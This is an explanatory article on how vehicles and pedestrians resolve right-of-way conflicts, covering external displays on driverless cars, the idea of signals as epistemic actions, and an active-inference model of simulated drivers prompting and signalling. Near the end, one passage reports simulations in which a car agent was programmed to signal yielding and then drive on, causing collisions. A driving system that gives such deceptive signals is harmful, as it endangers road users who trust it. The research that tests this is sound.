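# Explicit signals between vehicles and pedestrians as actions that reduce uncertainty about intent

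## What does a pedestrian need to know about an approaching vehicle?

A traffic light, a marked crossing or distance usually decides whether a pedestrian or a vehicle goes first. When none of these does, the two road users have to settle it between them, mostly by how they move but sometimes with an explicit signal, such as a wave, a flash of the headlights or, on some newer vehicles, a lit display. Traffic psychologists, engineers and designers study how these signals work and whether self-driving vehicles need signals of their own.

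Suppose a pedestrian wants to cross a two-lane street away from any marked crossing, and a car about thirty metres away begins to slow. The pedestrian needs to know whether the driver has seen them, whether the car will stop or only slow down, and, if it stops, whether it is stopping for them, for a parking space, or for somebody else further along the kerb. The slowing alone doesn't answer these questions. *eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) points out that deceleration can mean that a vehicle is yielding, that it is approaching with caution, or that its driver or driving system is unsure what to do.

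People who see a vehicle can still misjudge the situation. In their review of the field, *External human–machine interfaces*, de Winter and Dodou (2022) cite an analysis by Habibovic and Davidsson of 56 European intersection crashes involving 20 pedestrians and 36 cyclists. In 36 of the 56 crashes, the pedestrian or cyclist had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation, for example by assuming that the driver had also seen them and would make allowance for them.

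The driver is also uncertain about the pedestrian, who may be about to step out, waiting for a gap or waiting for a bus, and may not have noticed the car. An automated driving system has to resolve the same uncertainty from camera images and other sensor data. In 2022, de Winter and Dodou wrote that it is hard for computer vision to anticipate whether someone standing on the kerb is about to cross, because the evidence lies in posture and small body movements. The two sides may collide if each expects the other to wait, and they end up in a deadlock, with both stopped, if each expects the other to go.

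### Space-sharing conflicts and two kinds of communication

Safety engineers, game theorists, sociologists and linguists have all studied such encounters using different vocabularies. In *Defining interactions*, Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020) proposed a common set of terms, which much of the later work uses. They start from the space-sharing conflict, an observable situation from which one can reasonably infer that two or more road users intend to occupy the same place at the same time in the near future. The pedestrian and the slowing car are in such a conflict. The older engineering term "traffic conflict" would not cover them because it requires a collision course, and a car that brakes early may never be on one.

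Whether a situation counts as a conflict under this definition depends on whose point of view is taken. Markkula and colleagues give the example of a driver who sees a pedestrian absorbed in a phone and walking towards the road. The conflict is obvious to the driver, but the pedestrian, who hasn't seen the car, is aware of none. A bystander who thinks the pedestrian has probably noticed the car might call it only a potential conflict. This dependence on viewpoint makes the definition more useful for explaining what road users do, because they act on the information they have.

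A space-sharing conflict ends for an observer once they no longer judge that both parties are heading for the same space. Either a change in someone's movement or new information can change that judgment. A driver's wave, for example, may end the conflict for the pedestrian who sees it, even though the wave does not change the car's speed.

In the same framework, an interaction is a situation in which the behaviour of at least two road users can be interpreted as influenced by a space-sharing conflict between them. Both have to adapt. If the driver brakes on seeing the pedestrian, and the pedestrian then leans forward and starts to walk, they have interacted. If the pedestrian waits while the car goes by at constant speed and its driver pays no noticeable attention, the encounter is not an interaction, because only the pedestrian has adapted.

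Communication comes in two kinds, and the test is whether the behaviour does anything besides communicate:

- Implicit communication affects the road user's own movement or perception, and others can at the same time read it as a signal or a request. Braking early to show that one will yield is an example.
- Explicit communication leaves the road user's own movement and perception as they were, and others can still read it as a signal or a request. A hand gesture is an example, as are the horn and a flash of the headlights.

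Neither definition requires an intent to communicate. A driver who slows to read a street sign gives the pedestrian information, though it is misleading. In *Resolving space-sharing conflicts in road user interactions through uncertainty reduction*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) adopt both definitions and treat explicit communication as an epistemic action, meaning one taken for the information it yields.

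Explicit signals can be ambiguous. In the catalogue of observed behaviours that Markkula and colleagues compiled from earlier fieldwork, drivers flash their headlights both to yield and to announce that they will go first. Requests and statements also tend to occur together in the catalogue. A driver who waves a pedestrian across is asking the pedestrian to move and indicating that the car will wait. In the literature they reviewed, the researchers found no report of a road user making a request that revealed nothing about the sender's own plans.

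### Why vehicles without a driver raised the question again

A driver can signal to pedestrians by waving, nodding or flashing the lights, but a driverless car needs a built-in substitute. TechRadar's *Google's self-driving cars might try and talk to pedestrians* describes a Google patent for electronic signs on the body of the car that would show people who might cross in front of it what it is about to do.

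Around 2015 and 2016, several car manufacturers presented concept cars with light strips, text panels and projections onto the road, and academic researchers took up the subject. According to de Winter and Dodou, the usual argument was that automation removes the driver's eye contact and gestures, leaving a "social interaction void". The devices meant to fill it are called external human-machine interfaces (eHMIs), a term that seems to date from about 2016. They use lights, text, symbols and sounds on the outside of a vehicle to communicate with people nearby. Some question whether the void exists, since human drivers and pedestrians rarely use explicit signals.

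*Taming the eHMI jungle* (Dey, Habibovic and colleagues, 2020) covers 70 concepts for external human-machine interfaces (eHMIs), collected from academic papers, patents and company demonstrations up to the middle of 2019. Many existed only as drawings or videos. Forty-two of the 70 addressed pedestrians alone.

The question is now practical because pedestrians already encounter driverless taxis. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was operating in 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, according to regulatory data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Waymo's cars can carry a simple eHMI. TechSpot's *Waymo driverless cars will introduce new visual cues to state their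 intentions* describes the company's plan to display the cars' intentions on the lit roof dome, starting with two messages.

### What a display can tell a pedestrian

The pedestrian at the kerb needed to know more than one thing about the vehicle, and an eHMI that conveys one of them may not help with the others. Researchers categorise the possible messages differently. The division below follows the main categories in Dey and colleagues and adds automation status from their list of vehicle states.

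| Message type | Example | What the pedestrian learns | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation status | A light that is on whenever the vehicle drives itself | Why nobody is at the wheel | Whether the vehicle will stop |
| Perception | "I see you" | That the vehicle has detected someone | Whether it will give way |
| Current state | "I am braking" | What the vehicle is doing now | Whether it will stop completely, and for whom |
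| Intent | "I am giving way" | What the vehicle will do next | Often, for whom |
| Instruction | "Please cross" | What the vehicle's designers want the pedestrian to do | Whether the rest of the road is clear |

Designers have mostly favoured signalling intent. In negotiations over right of way, 39 of the 70 concepts conveyed what the vehicle was going to do, while only two conveyed its current action, such as "engaging brakes". Sixteen separately indicated that the automation was active. *External HMI for self-driving vehicles* (Faas, Mathis and Baumann, 2020) examined what pedestrians need to know about a self-driving car and offers some support for this preference. Showing automation status explained the missing driver, and adding intent brought a further improvement. Participants considered it a gimmick for the vehicle to show what it had perceived. This is a little surprising, since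 "has it seen me?" is a natural question, but perhaps a vehicle that signals it is giving way already implies that it has.

Instructions are the most disputed type, and de Winter and Dodou set out both sides. A pedestrian who obeys the word WALK may step in front of a second vehicle arriving at the same moment, or may have read a message meant for someone else. But people understand such text quickly, and they already obey traffic lights that instruct them in much the same way. The international standards body ISO (2025) has published design guidance on visual communication from driverless vehicles. Lee and Domeyer summarise this guidance and an earlier ISO report in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*. According to their summary, an eHMI should not advise other road users, because its designers can't foresee every situation. It should also agree with the vehicle's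 motion and keep to three messages or fewer. ISO takes no position in either document on whether vehicles need an eHMI.

In practice, signals of intent are hard to separate from instructions. Dey and colleagues note that a pedestrian may take a display of yielding intent to mean "the car is asking me to cross". Even a plain word like GO on the front of a car could mean that the pedestrian should go or that the car will. In *Crowdsourced Assessment of 227 Text-Based eHMIs for a Crossing Scenario*, Bazilinskyy, Dodou and de Winter call a text egocentric if it refers to the pedestrian's action and allocentric if it refers to the vehicle's. They collected 227 texts to test because nobody had agreed on the right phrasing.

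Abstract lights don't depend on language, but people have to learn what they mean. Colley and colleagues used a common design, a cyan band around the vehicle that pulses slowly when the vehicle intends to yield.

### How researchers measure coordination

To find out whether any of this helps, researchers need to measure how well an encounter went. They often use crossing initiation time, the time from when a gap opens until the pedestrian starts to cross. It is objective and easy to compare between conditions, but it reveals little about why someone was quick. Lee and Domeyer describe a study by Harkin and colleagues in which people set off sooner in front of an apparently driverless car than in front of an ordinary one, and also turned their heads towards it more often, during the crossing and afterwards. They may have been confident, curious or keen to get across quickly. Crossing initiation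 time can also miss drawbacks such as distraction. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) reports that an eHMI improved the interaction for some pedestrians but may also have distracted them more.

Starting to cross early helps a pedestrian only if the vehicle stops, so some experiments include vehicles that don't yield, and count how many people cross anyway and how many would have been hit. Other experiments ask for a continuous judgement. In one by De Clercq and colleagues, which de Winter and Dodou describe, participants held down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross. This shows how their feeling of safety changed as the car approached, but not whether they would have stepped into the road.

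Ratings of trust, safety and mental effort are the easiest measures to collect but the least directly tied to behaviour. In a study by Cefkin and colleagues in busy traffic, pedestrians said afterwards that they had not noticed the light strip on the car, but most said they liked the idea of it. Dey and colleagues found it difficult to compare results across designs because so many different measures are in use.

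Roadside observation records people who have their own reasons to cross, and it is the best evidence of which signals they use and how often. But observers cannot see intentions, so they have to infer whether a pedestrian wanted to cross or whether a driver slowed for her. They also don't control who signals, and drivers who wave may differ in other ways from those who don't.

In Wizard of Oz experiments, a hidden driver makes a car on an ordinary street appear driverless. Experimenters can control the vehicle in natural surroundings, but people often don't notice that the driver seems to be missing. Only 18.7% of the road users in the study by Harkin and colleagues correctly identified the vehicle as automated. In another hidden-driver study that Lee and Domeyer review, Berge and colleagues found that 30% of cyclists noticed the missing driver, and 98% did when prompted. If people behave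 no differently around such a car, it may be because they took it for a normal one. Test tracks and closed car parks make it easier to direct attention to the vehicle, and they keep its real size, sound and braking, but they remove most of the other traffic.

Virtual reality allows experimenters to repeat an encounter exactly and to stage failures that would be unethical on a road. Most virtual reality studies of pedestrians use a headset. Some use a walk-in simulator, a room-sized cube with the street projected onto several of its walls, which is expensive to build and run. Online studies with videos or pictures reach many more people, but participants respond while seated. Participants cannot get hurt in any of these studies, so the results are better evidence for differences between displays than for how much risk people would accept on a real road. The scenes also tend to be sparse, often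 with one pedestrian and one vehicle. In a study with 40 participants, Colley and colleagues tried to correct for this by adding other traffic, bystanders and a cyclist who cut across the participant's path.

Even in that study the car's behaviour was scripted. The first automated vehicle to arrive in the near lane after 18 seconds stopped for the pedestrian, whatever the pedestrian was doing. This is good experimental practice, but it means that only the pedestrian was adapting, so the encounter was not an interaction as Markkula and colleagues define it. In a study from the special issue that Lee and Domeyer edited, Yang and colleagues linked a pedestrian simulator to a driving simulator so that two people could respond to each other in the same virtual street.

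## What makes a signal an epistemic action?

Schumann and colleagues apply the term "epistemic action" to explicit signals. The term comes from research on a single-player video game, and researchers have since stretched its meaning. It fits well when a pedestrian catches a driver's eye to find out whether he is stopping. It fits less well when the driver waves her across, because he already knows that he is stopping.

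### Moves that make thinking easier

Kirsh and Maglio introduced the distinction between epistemic and pragmatic action in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action* (1994), using records of people playing Tetris. In this game, pieces made of four squares fall one at a time, and the player turns them and shifts them sideways to fill complete rows. Standard models of skilled behaviour assumed that a player decides where a piece should go before moving it, so a piece with four different orientations would need 1.5 turns on average. Players turned their pieces more often than this. Occasionally they started within a tenth of a second of a piece's appearance, when part of it was still off the screen and they could hardly have planned anything.

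Kirsh and Maglio's explanation is that turning a piece and looking at it is quicker than imagining it turned. A quarter turn takes as little as 100 milliseconds with the key, while they estimated from a pilot test with three players that imagining one takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds. Players also sometimes slid a piece to the side wall and back before dropping it. This moved the piece away from its target, but it let them count columns from a fixed point. They did this before only about 1% of drops, and more often when the piece had far to fall, which is when the column is easiest to misjudge.

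In their terms, a pragmatic action's main function is to bring the agent closer to a physical goal. An epistemic action is a physical action whose main function is to improve the agent's own thinking, by reducing how much they have to remember, how many mental steps they need or how likely they are to make a mistake. In this narrow sense, the agent could have reached the same answer by thinking alone, but more slowly or less reliably.

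Some of Kirsh and Maglio's examples don't fit the narrow sense. When a piece first enters the screen, only its lowest part is visible, and turning it exposes the hidden squares 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. Players did this more often when the visible part could belong to more than one kind of piece. Kirsh and Maglio also mention scouting unfamiliar terrain before choosing a campsite. Thinking alone could not reveal the hidden squares or the terrain. Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, noticed the mismatch and did not count the early turns as epistemic actions, arguing that they make planning possible and so are mainly pragmatic.

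The dispute matters for traffic because a prompt, a signal used to ask another road user to show what they intend, resembles the early turn. A pedestrian can guess from a car's speed whether it will stop, but she can't find out by thinking harder, because the answer depends on the driver. On the strict reading that Destefano and colleagues apply, prompting the driver would not be an epistemic action. It would count only if the term also covers actions that uncover hidden information, as Kirsh and Maglio's looser descriptions allow.

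Kirsh and Maglio compare their players with a shopper who doesn't know what cameras cost, an example from the economist George Stigler. If the shopper knows roughly how prices vary, we can calculate the value of visiting one more shop without knowing how he reasons. The value of turning a Tetris piece, by contrast, depends on what the player is computing at that moment. A pedestrian who asks about a driver's intent is more like the shopper. She lacks a fact about the world, and the value of asking depends on how unsure she is of it and what she could do with the answer. The value of a prompt is therefore easier to calculate than that of most moves in Tetris.

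### Does the wider meaning still pick anything out?

In the theory of active inference, agents hold probabilistic beliefs and choose actions that both serve their preferences and reduce their uncertainty. A modeller scores each possible course of action on two things. Epistemic value is the information the agent expects to gain, and pragmatic value is how well the expected results match the agent's preferences, with effort and risk counted against it. Under this theory, any action chosen for its expected information is epistemic, whether or not it saves any thinking. Schumann and colleagues therefore compare a prompt to scanning an intersection or checking the mirror before changing lanes. Kirsh and Maglio had set such cases aside because they wanted to explain ordinary movements rather than where people look.

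Loader (2012), in *The epistemic/pragmatic dichotomy*, objects that epistemic and pragmatic actions overlap so much that the distinction is flawed. He adds that "epistemic action" stops being a useful term if it covers too much. Kirsh and Maglio had already conceded that the two overlap, since turning a piece towards its final orientation may also help a player recognise it sooner.

Overlap causes little trouble in active inference, because every action has both an epistemic and a pragmatic value, and the modeller adds them up. But "epistemic action" then describes any action that the agent would not have chosen without the information it expected to gain, rather than a separate class of behaviour. In the Tetris data, players made their extra moves more often when they had more to find out. This suggests that if a behaviour disappears once the person knows the answer, they were probably doing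 it for the information.

Explicit signals do well on this test, at least when people use them to ask something. Raising a hand takes a pedestrian a little effort and doesn't bring her closer to the far kerb, so she has no reason to do it if she already knows that the car will stop. A step into the road is much harder to classify, because she would also take it if she were sure the car would stop.

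Loader's worry that the term is too broad is more serious. Almost everything a road user does changes somebody's uncertainty. A car that holds its speed gives the pedestrian evidence that it won't stop, and so does the sound of its engine. If changing someone's beliefs were enough, most behaviour on the road would count as epistemic action. The term remains useful only if it is limited to behaviour the agent chose for the information it provides, and if it is clear whose uncertainty the behaviour should reduce.

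### Asking and telling

A prompt reduces the sender's uncertainty, whereas a yielding signal, which means "I will let you go first", reduces the receiver's. For example, a driver's wave informs the pedestrian of the driver's plans, which the driver already knows.

Schumann and colleagues build this difference into their model, which simulates two vehicles approaching an intersection. An agent prompts the other when the epistemic value of doing so outweighs the effort. Its reason for sending a yielding signal is pragmatic. If it believes that the other agent is asking, and it plans to go second anyway, it incurs a penalty for staying silent, which represents a preference for being cooperative. The signal still mainly affects the other agent, which becomes more confident that it can go first. The researchers introduce all explicit communication as epistemic action, but in their model only the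 prompt is meant to gain information for its sender. The model also gives drivers no reason to signal that they will yield before anyone has asked.

The simplest response is that only the prompt is an epistemic action. This agrees with usual practice in active inference. As Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo (2022) note in *Interactive Inference*, epistemic behaviour in most such studies means lowering one's own uncertainty. Most eHMIs would then fall outside the theory's main idea, because they inform or instruct pedestrians and are rarely used to ask them anything. That is acceptable, because a display can be very informative for a pedestrian even if the vehicle does not use it to learn.

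#### Asking and answering as one joint act

The question and the answer may also work as a pair that reduces an uncertainty both people share. Vasil, Badcock and colleagues (2020) come close to this view in *A World Unto Itself*. They propose that humans have evolved to expect their mental states to be aligned with other people's, and that they communicate to gather evidence for this expectation. Asking what something is called and pointing something out would then both be ways of gathering that evidence.

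They support this with an experiment in which one-year-olds pointed at things for an adult. When the adult did not look back and forth between them and the object or share their emotion, the infants were dissatisfied, and over repeated trials they pointed less. Since pointing is a way of telling, this is good evidence that people who tell also want feedback. It is weaker evidence for an evolved expectation of alignment, because an infant who just liked the adult's attention might behave similarly.

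Pezzulo, Knoblich and colleagues (2026) are more specific about what the two people share. In *A predictive processing framework for joint action and communication*, they assume that people acting together use agent-neutral models, which predict the outcome of the interaction regardless of who brings it about. At a crossing, such a model might predict that one party goes and the other waits. People update these models by shaping each other's predictions, with or without words. If this is right, a prompt and its reply revise one shared expectation, and it matters less which person was unsure.

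The idea is close to common ground, a concept Schumann and colleagues take from Clark and Brennan's 1991 work on how people in conversation establish that they understand each other. Vasil and colleagues define common ground as the knowledge, beliefs and other mental states that people infer they reliably share. The more common ground two people have, the less they need to communicate. Two drivers who know the same priority rule and agree about who arrived first do not need to wave. They need a wave when they have applied the rule differently or when no rule applies.

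The joint view may not fit an encounter at the kerb. A driver and a pedestrian meet for a few seconds, and each may prefer to go first, unlike people singing a duet or carrying a table together. Schumann and colleagues give each agent a separate model and treat the shared model as something that arises when the agents' expectations match. Neither agent can count on it beforehand, and no joint agent exists to choose the signal. A prompt that gets no reply is also hard to explain on the joint view, because the sender has completed an action, and may have learned from the silence, but only half of the supposed joint act has taken place.

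Alignment may also be unnecessary for a crossing. *Active Inference and Cooperative Communication* criticises Vasil and colleagues' account and proposes an ecological one, in which communication guides what people do together and need not align their minds. The pedestrian has to know that the car will stay where it is until she is across, but not why the driver stopped or what he thinks of her.

#### What the sender gains by telling

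Signalling intent may also help the sender, because it makes the receiver easier to predict. Maisto and colleagues show how this can work in a simulated maze, where two agents, a leader and a follower, have to reach the same button, either red or blue. Only the leader knows which colour is correct. It can take a three-move route that doesn't reveal its target until the last move, or a five-move detour that makes sense only if it is heading for the correct button.

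Over 100 repetitions, leaders mostly took the detour in the first five trials. As the followers became more certain, leaders chose the short route more often, and from about the tenth trial it was the more likely choice. When the researchers removed the epistemic part of the score, leaders took the detour less often and pairs needed longer to coordinate.

Maisto and colleagues call the detour a social epistemic action because it lowers the follower's uncertainty. But given how they set up the leader's beliefs, the detour can also be described as a way for the leader to lower its own uncertainty. The leader knows its own target but starts out unsure whether the follower will go to the same button or the other one. It can expect to resolve this by showing where it is going. Similarly, a driver who has stopped for a pedestrian knows that he is waiting but not whether she will go, and a wave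 should make that clearer.

This is the best case for counting a yielding signal as an epistemic action, but it has limits. The agents in the maze win or lose together, and Maisto and colleagues leave competitive and mixed situations to future work. The leader also communicates implicitly, through its route, so the result applies to a wave only by analogy. And the leader's detour gives the follower a reason to choose one action over another, rather than revealing what the follower was already going to do. Making someone's behavior predictable is different from finding out what they intend, even if the sender ends up equally certain.

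It therefore seems best to use "epistemic action" for prompts, and to extend it to telling only when the sender is waiting to see what the other person does, as when a driver waves and watches for the pedestrian to move. A driver who waves out of politeness and then looks at his phone also tells the pedestrian something, but he isn't trying to learn anything.

### How a signal can inform the person who sends it

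Markkula and colleagues' definition of explicit communication excludes anything that affects the sender's own perception. This seems to rule out all prompts, because the purpose of a prompt is to find something out.

The information from a signal comes with the reply. A pedestrian who raises a hand sees the same street as before until the driver nods, flashes the lights or brakes. A driver who checks the mirror, by contrast, sees something new at once, without anyone else's cooperation. Vasil and colleagues argue more generally that the only evidence about another person's mind is what that person is observed to do. The definition and the theory are compatible as long as "affecting perception" means affecting it directly.

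A prompt is less reliable than the actions Kirsh and Maglio studied because it depends on someone else. They point out that a Tetris player can build the rotate key into their thinking because it always does the same thing, with no other agents to change the result. A driver may miss, misread or ignore the prompt.

Even silence can carry information. In Schumann and colleagues' simulations, an agent that prompts and gets no answer at first becomes less uncertain about whether the other will yield, since a cooperative agent that meant to yield would have replied. This inference is riskier on a real road, because the driver may not have seen the prompt. In the model, only an explicit yielding signal directly updates an agent's belief about the other's intent to yield, whereas a real pedestrian who has just raised her hand would reasonably take firm braking as a "yes".

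### Cases that test the distinction

A glance to check for traffic is epistemic in the wider sense, because the pedestrian looks in order to learn. It isn't explicit communication, because it changes what she sees. If a driver notices her head turn and concludes that she has seen the car, the glance is also implicit communication, even if she didn't know anyone was watching.

It is harder to classify a deliberate stare, where a pedestrian who has already seen the car keeps looking at the driver until he looks back. Schumann and colleagues class prompts as explicit and mention seeking eye contact as one way to prompt. But under the definition they adopt, looking at someone should be implicit because it affects the looker's own perception. The stare does both, since it lets her ask the driver a question and see his answer. Vasil and colleagues describe eye contact as an ostensive cue, a behaviour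 that shows a person means to communicate, and this is probably a better reason to call the stare a prompt. The stare gets her an answer only if the driver notices it, whereas a glance informs her either way.

Loader's objection about overlap is strongest when a pedestrian puts a foot off the kerb. The step takes her closer to the other side, shows the driver that she wants to cross, and lets her see whether he slows down. If she would have stepped out anyway, the step is mainly pragmatic. If she puts one foot in the road, watches the car and is ready to pull back, her step is something like a Tetris player sliding a piece to the wall and back.

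A pedestrian who steps out and then steps back may be trying to find out what a car will do, or she may have changed her mind, and an observer would have trouble telling which. Destefano and colleagues had the same problem with their game records, in which a player who moved a piece one way and then the other might have been checking its position or might have changed their mind. It would help to know whether pedestrians step out and back more often when a car's behaviour is ambiguous.

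Sounding a horn is an explicit signal, but it can be either a pragmatic or an epistemic action. It is pragmatic when a driver honks to make a pedestrian stop, because the driver wants the pedestrian to act rather than answer, even though the driver's action consists only of communication. The same driver might tap the horn to find out whether someone looking at a phone has noticed the car. This is an epistemic action, and the pedestrian can answer by looking up.

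A light that is always on while a vehicle drives itself can inform pedestrians, but showing it isn't an epistemic action, because the light would be on even in an empty street. It is more like a road sign. Schumann and colleagues describe stop signs and lane markings as deontic cues, Vasil and colleagues' term for things in a shared environment that people have learned to respond to in a particular way.

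A display that lights up whenever the vehicle yields is a little closer to an epistemic action because it depends on the situation, but it still doesn't depend on whether the pedestrian is in doubt. To behave like the leader in the maze, a vehicle would have to estimate how unsure the pedestrian is, signal more clearly when she hesitates, and stop signaling once she has understood.

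## When is it worth asking the other road user what they intend?

Asking takes a little effort, so there should be a level of doubt below which it isn't worth doing. Schumann and colleagues at Delft University of Technology and Waymo calculate that level with a model based on active inference. Both agents in their model are cars, so the result needs some adapting for pedestrians, but the rule is simple enough to work out by hand.

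### From looking to asking

The model grew out of earlier work on drivers who look for hazards they can't yet see. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2023) simulated a driver who approaches a parked bus at 10 metres per second and believes there is a 20% chance that a pedestrian is standing behind it. If the car can only go straight, it slows down until the driver can see past the bus, then speeds up again. When the car could also move sideways, it drifted to the left of its lane, which let the driver see behind the bus about a second earlier. The simulated driver prefers the middle of the lane, but valued the information more than staying there.

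The value of looking depends on the driver's beliefs, which may not match the real danger. The researchers made the simulated driver certain that nobody was behind the bus, although it had no grounds for this, and it drove past at full speed without moving over to look.

They also simulated a driver who kept looking away from an empty road, as if to text. His uncertainty about the car's position in the lane grew while he looked away, until a glance back at the road was worth more than continuing to look at the phone. When the lane was 2.5 metres wide instead of 3, he looked away for shorter periods and drove more slowly, in line with experiments on human drivers.

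Schumann and colleagues apply the same trade-off to asking another driver what they intend. The agent is now uncertain about that driver's intentions rather than about the lane or the space behind a bus. They give it two extra actions, prompting the other car and signalling that it will yield.

### How a simulated driver chooses what to do

The driving part of the model comes from Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. Each agent repeats these steps at short intervals:

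1. It observes the other car's position, speed and signals, and combines them with what it expected to see, using Bayes' rule. It stores the resulting belief as a set of samples, each of which is a complete guess about the situation. The more the samples agree, the more certain the agent is.
2. It predicts where the other car could go. It assumes that the car will roughly keep its present speed and direction, with some random variation, and gives less weight to futures in which the other driver breaks a traffic norm. If the other car runs a stop sign in a predicted future, for instance, the agent multiplies the weight of that future by 0.02.
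3. It generates candidate plans, each a sequence of accelerations and steering movements over the next few seconds. It keeps the plans that score best and searches for better ones close to them.
4. It scores each plan by its expected free energy, a quantity that agents in active inference try to keep as low as possible.
5. It switches to a completely new plan only after enough surprise has built up. Until then it extends its current plan by one step.

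Expected free energy combines the two values that the theory assigns to any action, added up over the planning period:

expected free energy = −(pragmatic value + epistemic value)

To calculate pragmatic value, the modeller writes the agent's preferences as a probability distribution. An agent that wants to drive at about 10 metres per second gives that speed a high probability and gives a collision a probability close to zero. The pragmatic value of a plan is the average logarithm of the probability that this distribution gives to what the agent expects to observe. This puts preferences and information on the same logarithmic scale, which Engström and colleagues describe as a common currency, so the two can be added.

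In this model, surprise is the gap between the best possible pragmatic value and the value the agent now expects from its current plan. The agent adds up this gap over time and makes a new plan once the total reaches a threshold. The total rises quickly if a collision looks likely and slowly if the situation is only slightly awkward. The model can therefore reproduce the delay before people react. Researchers use a similar mechanism to model pedestrians deciding when to cross.

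The agent can signal before the threshold is reached. At every time step, it decides whether to prompt and whether to signal that it will yield. It also revises its driving plan as soon as it perceives a yielding signal from the other car.

### How much doubt makes asking worthwhile?

The epistemic value of a prompt depends on entropy, which measures how uncertain someone is about an outcome. Suppose the other driver will either yield or not, and the agent believes that he will yield with probability p. The entropy is then

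H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Entropy is the average surprise the agent can expect from the answer. If p is 0.9, a "yes" is hardly surprising (−ln 0.9 is about 0.11) and a "no" is very surprising (−ln 0.1 is about 2.30). But the agent expects a "no" only one time in ten, so the average is about 0.33. Entropy is zero when the agent is certain either way. It is highest, at ln 2 or about 0.69, when both answers are equally likely.

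The epistemic value of an action is the entropy of what the agent expects to observe, minus the part of that entropy that comes from unreliable observation. For example, a driver who peers down a dark street may get many different impressions, but he learns little if the same empty street could have produced any of them.

If the agent doesn't ask, it expects to learn nothing new about the other driver's intent, so the epistemic value is roughly zero. If it does ask, it expects a clear and truthful answer, which will be "yes" with probability p and "no" otherwise. Since it expects no unreliability, there is nothing to subtract, and the epistemic value is the full entropy H(p). Schumann and colleagues set the effort of signalling at 0.125 on the same scale, which gives

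net value of asking ≈ H(p) − 0.125

The agent prompts when this is positive. (The paper lists the effort as −0.125 and then subtracts it, which would make it a bonus if taken literally, but the text makes clear that it is a cost.)

| Believed chance that the other will yield | Entropy | Net value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 97% | 0.13 | 0.01 |
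| 99% | 0.06 | −0.07 |

The value of asking is symmetric around 50%, so an agent that believes the chance is 10% gains as much from asking as one that believes it is 90%. Asking is worthwhile if the believed chance is between roughly 3% and 97%.

The researchers chose 0.125 while tuning the model and did not measure it in people. The exact figure doesn't matter much, because entropy stays fairly high until the agent is almost certain. Doubling the effort to 0.25 only narrows the range in which asking is worthwhile to between about 7% and 93%. At intersections with stop signs, however, the researchers multiplied the effort of signalling by ten until a car has stopped. This raises it to 1.25, which is more than the highest possible entropy, so by this rule an agent there should never ask before it has stopped.

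In the simulations, most prompts came when the net value of asking was highest. The match was imperfect because the researchers had not saved the agents' predictions during the runs and had to reconstruct them afterwards with slightly different random noise.

The rule also assumes that the answer is perfectly reliable, but real answers, such as a flash of the headlights, are often ambiguous. If the agent expects to read the reply correctly only 80% of the time, the net value of asking at p = 0.5, where the agent is most unsure, falls from 0.57 to about 0.07. Asking is then worthwhile only if the believed chance of yielding is between about 20% and 80%.

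### Why the other agent answers

Whether an agent replies depends on the penalty for staying silent rather than on the value of information. Schumann and colleagues set this penalty at 10,000, while a reply takes the same effort as a prompt, 0.125. The penalty is 80,000 times the effort, so an agent that has noticed a prompt and plans to go second will almost always answer.

An agent incurs the same penalty if it signals that it will yield while planning to go first. The agents are therefore honest and helpful because the researchers designed them to be. Game theorists study whether a driver who could gain by bluffing would answer honestly.

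An agent has to judge whether it will be second before it can answer. Where no priority rule applies, it compares how long each car would take to reach the intersection. The comparison includes some randomness, so a car that is half a second ahead has about an 82% chance of judging itself first. When the two times are equal, the chance is 50%, so the two cars can still take different roles.

The agent treats a perceived yielding signal as strong evidence, equal to eight observations in a row that the other car means to yield. A moment without a signal counts as only 0.15 of an observation that the car doesn't mean to yield, so the signal still affects the agent's belief after it ends.

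Once the receiver is certain that the other car has signaled an offer to yield, it multiplies by 0.02 the weight of any future in which that car enters first. The same factor applies to futures in which a car runs a stop sign, so a wave changes the prediction as much as a traffic rule does. If the other car entered first in 30 of 100 equally likely futures, applying the factor once would reduce their combined probability from 30% to less than 1%. The receiver may also go ahead without a penalty when the priority rule would have required it to wait.

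The receiver's trust in the other car's signal that it will yield depends on whether the car could still do so by braking at a plausible rate. If the car keeps coming at full speed, it would have to brake harder and harder to yield, so the receiver gradually stops expecting it to. When a car was programmed to signal that it would yield and then drive on, the receiver sometimes noticed the deception too late to avoid a collision.

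### What happened when the simulated cars met

In the simulations with honest agents, two cars approach an intersection on crossing roads at 10 metres per second. One starts 65 metres away and the other between 65 and 90 metres away. Each of the six starting gaps is run 50 times because the agents' planning varies randomly. Some simulations include road rules, namely stop signs and a "first come, first go" priority rule.

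| What the cars could use | Deadlocks when they started level | What happened when one had a lead |
|---|---|---|
| Movement only | Nearly half of runs | The leading car always went first if it was at least 5 metres ahead |
| Movement and road rules | 20% | Some deadlocks, and some runs in which the trailing car went first, even with large leads |
| Movement and signals | None | No deadlocks, though with small leads the trailing car sometimes went first |
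| Movement, road rules and signals | None | A few deadlocks |

The differences between conditions are large, but with only 50 runs, a result of no deadlocks is still compatible with a true deadlock rate of up to about 7%.

#### A deadlock and a rescue

In one run with movement only, the cars started level, predicted a collision at about the same time and braked about equally hard. After 8.6 seconds both had stopped, and neither agent was confident enough to go because each still thought the other might accelerate into the intersection. In another run from the same starting positions, one car happened to brake slightly harder. This gave the other car a small lead and made it more confident, the car that had braked harder slowed further, and the conflict ended. With movement only, cars that start level therefore rely on chance to create enough of a difference for one to go first.

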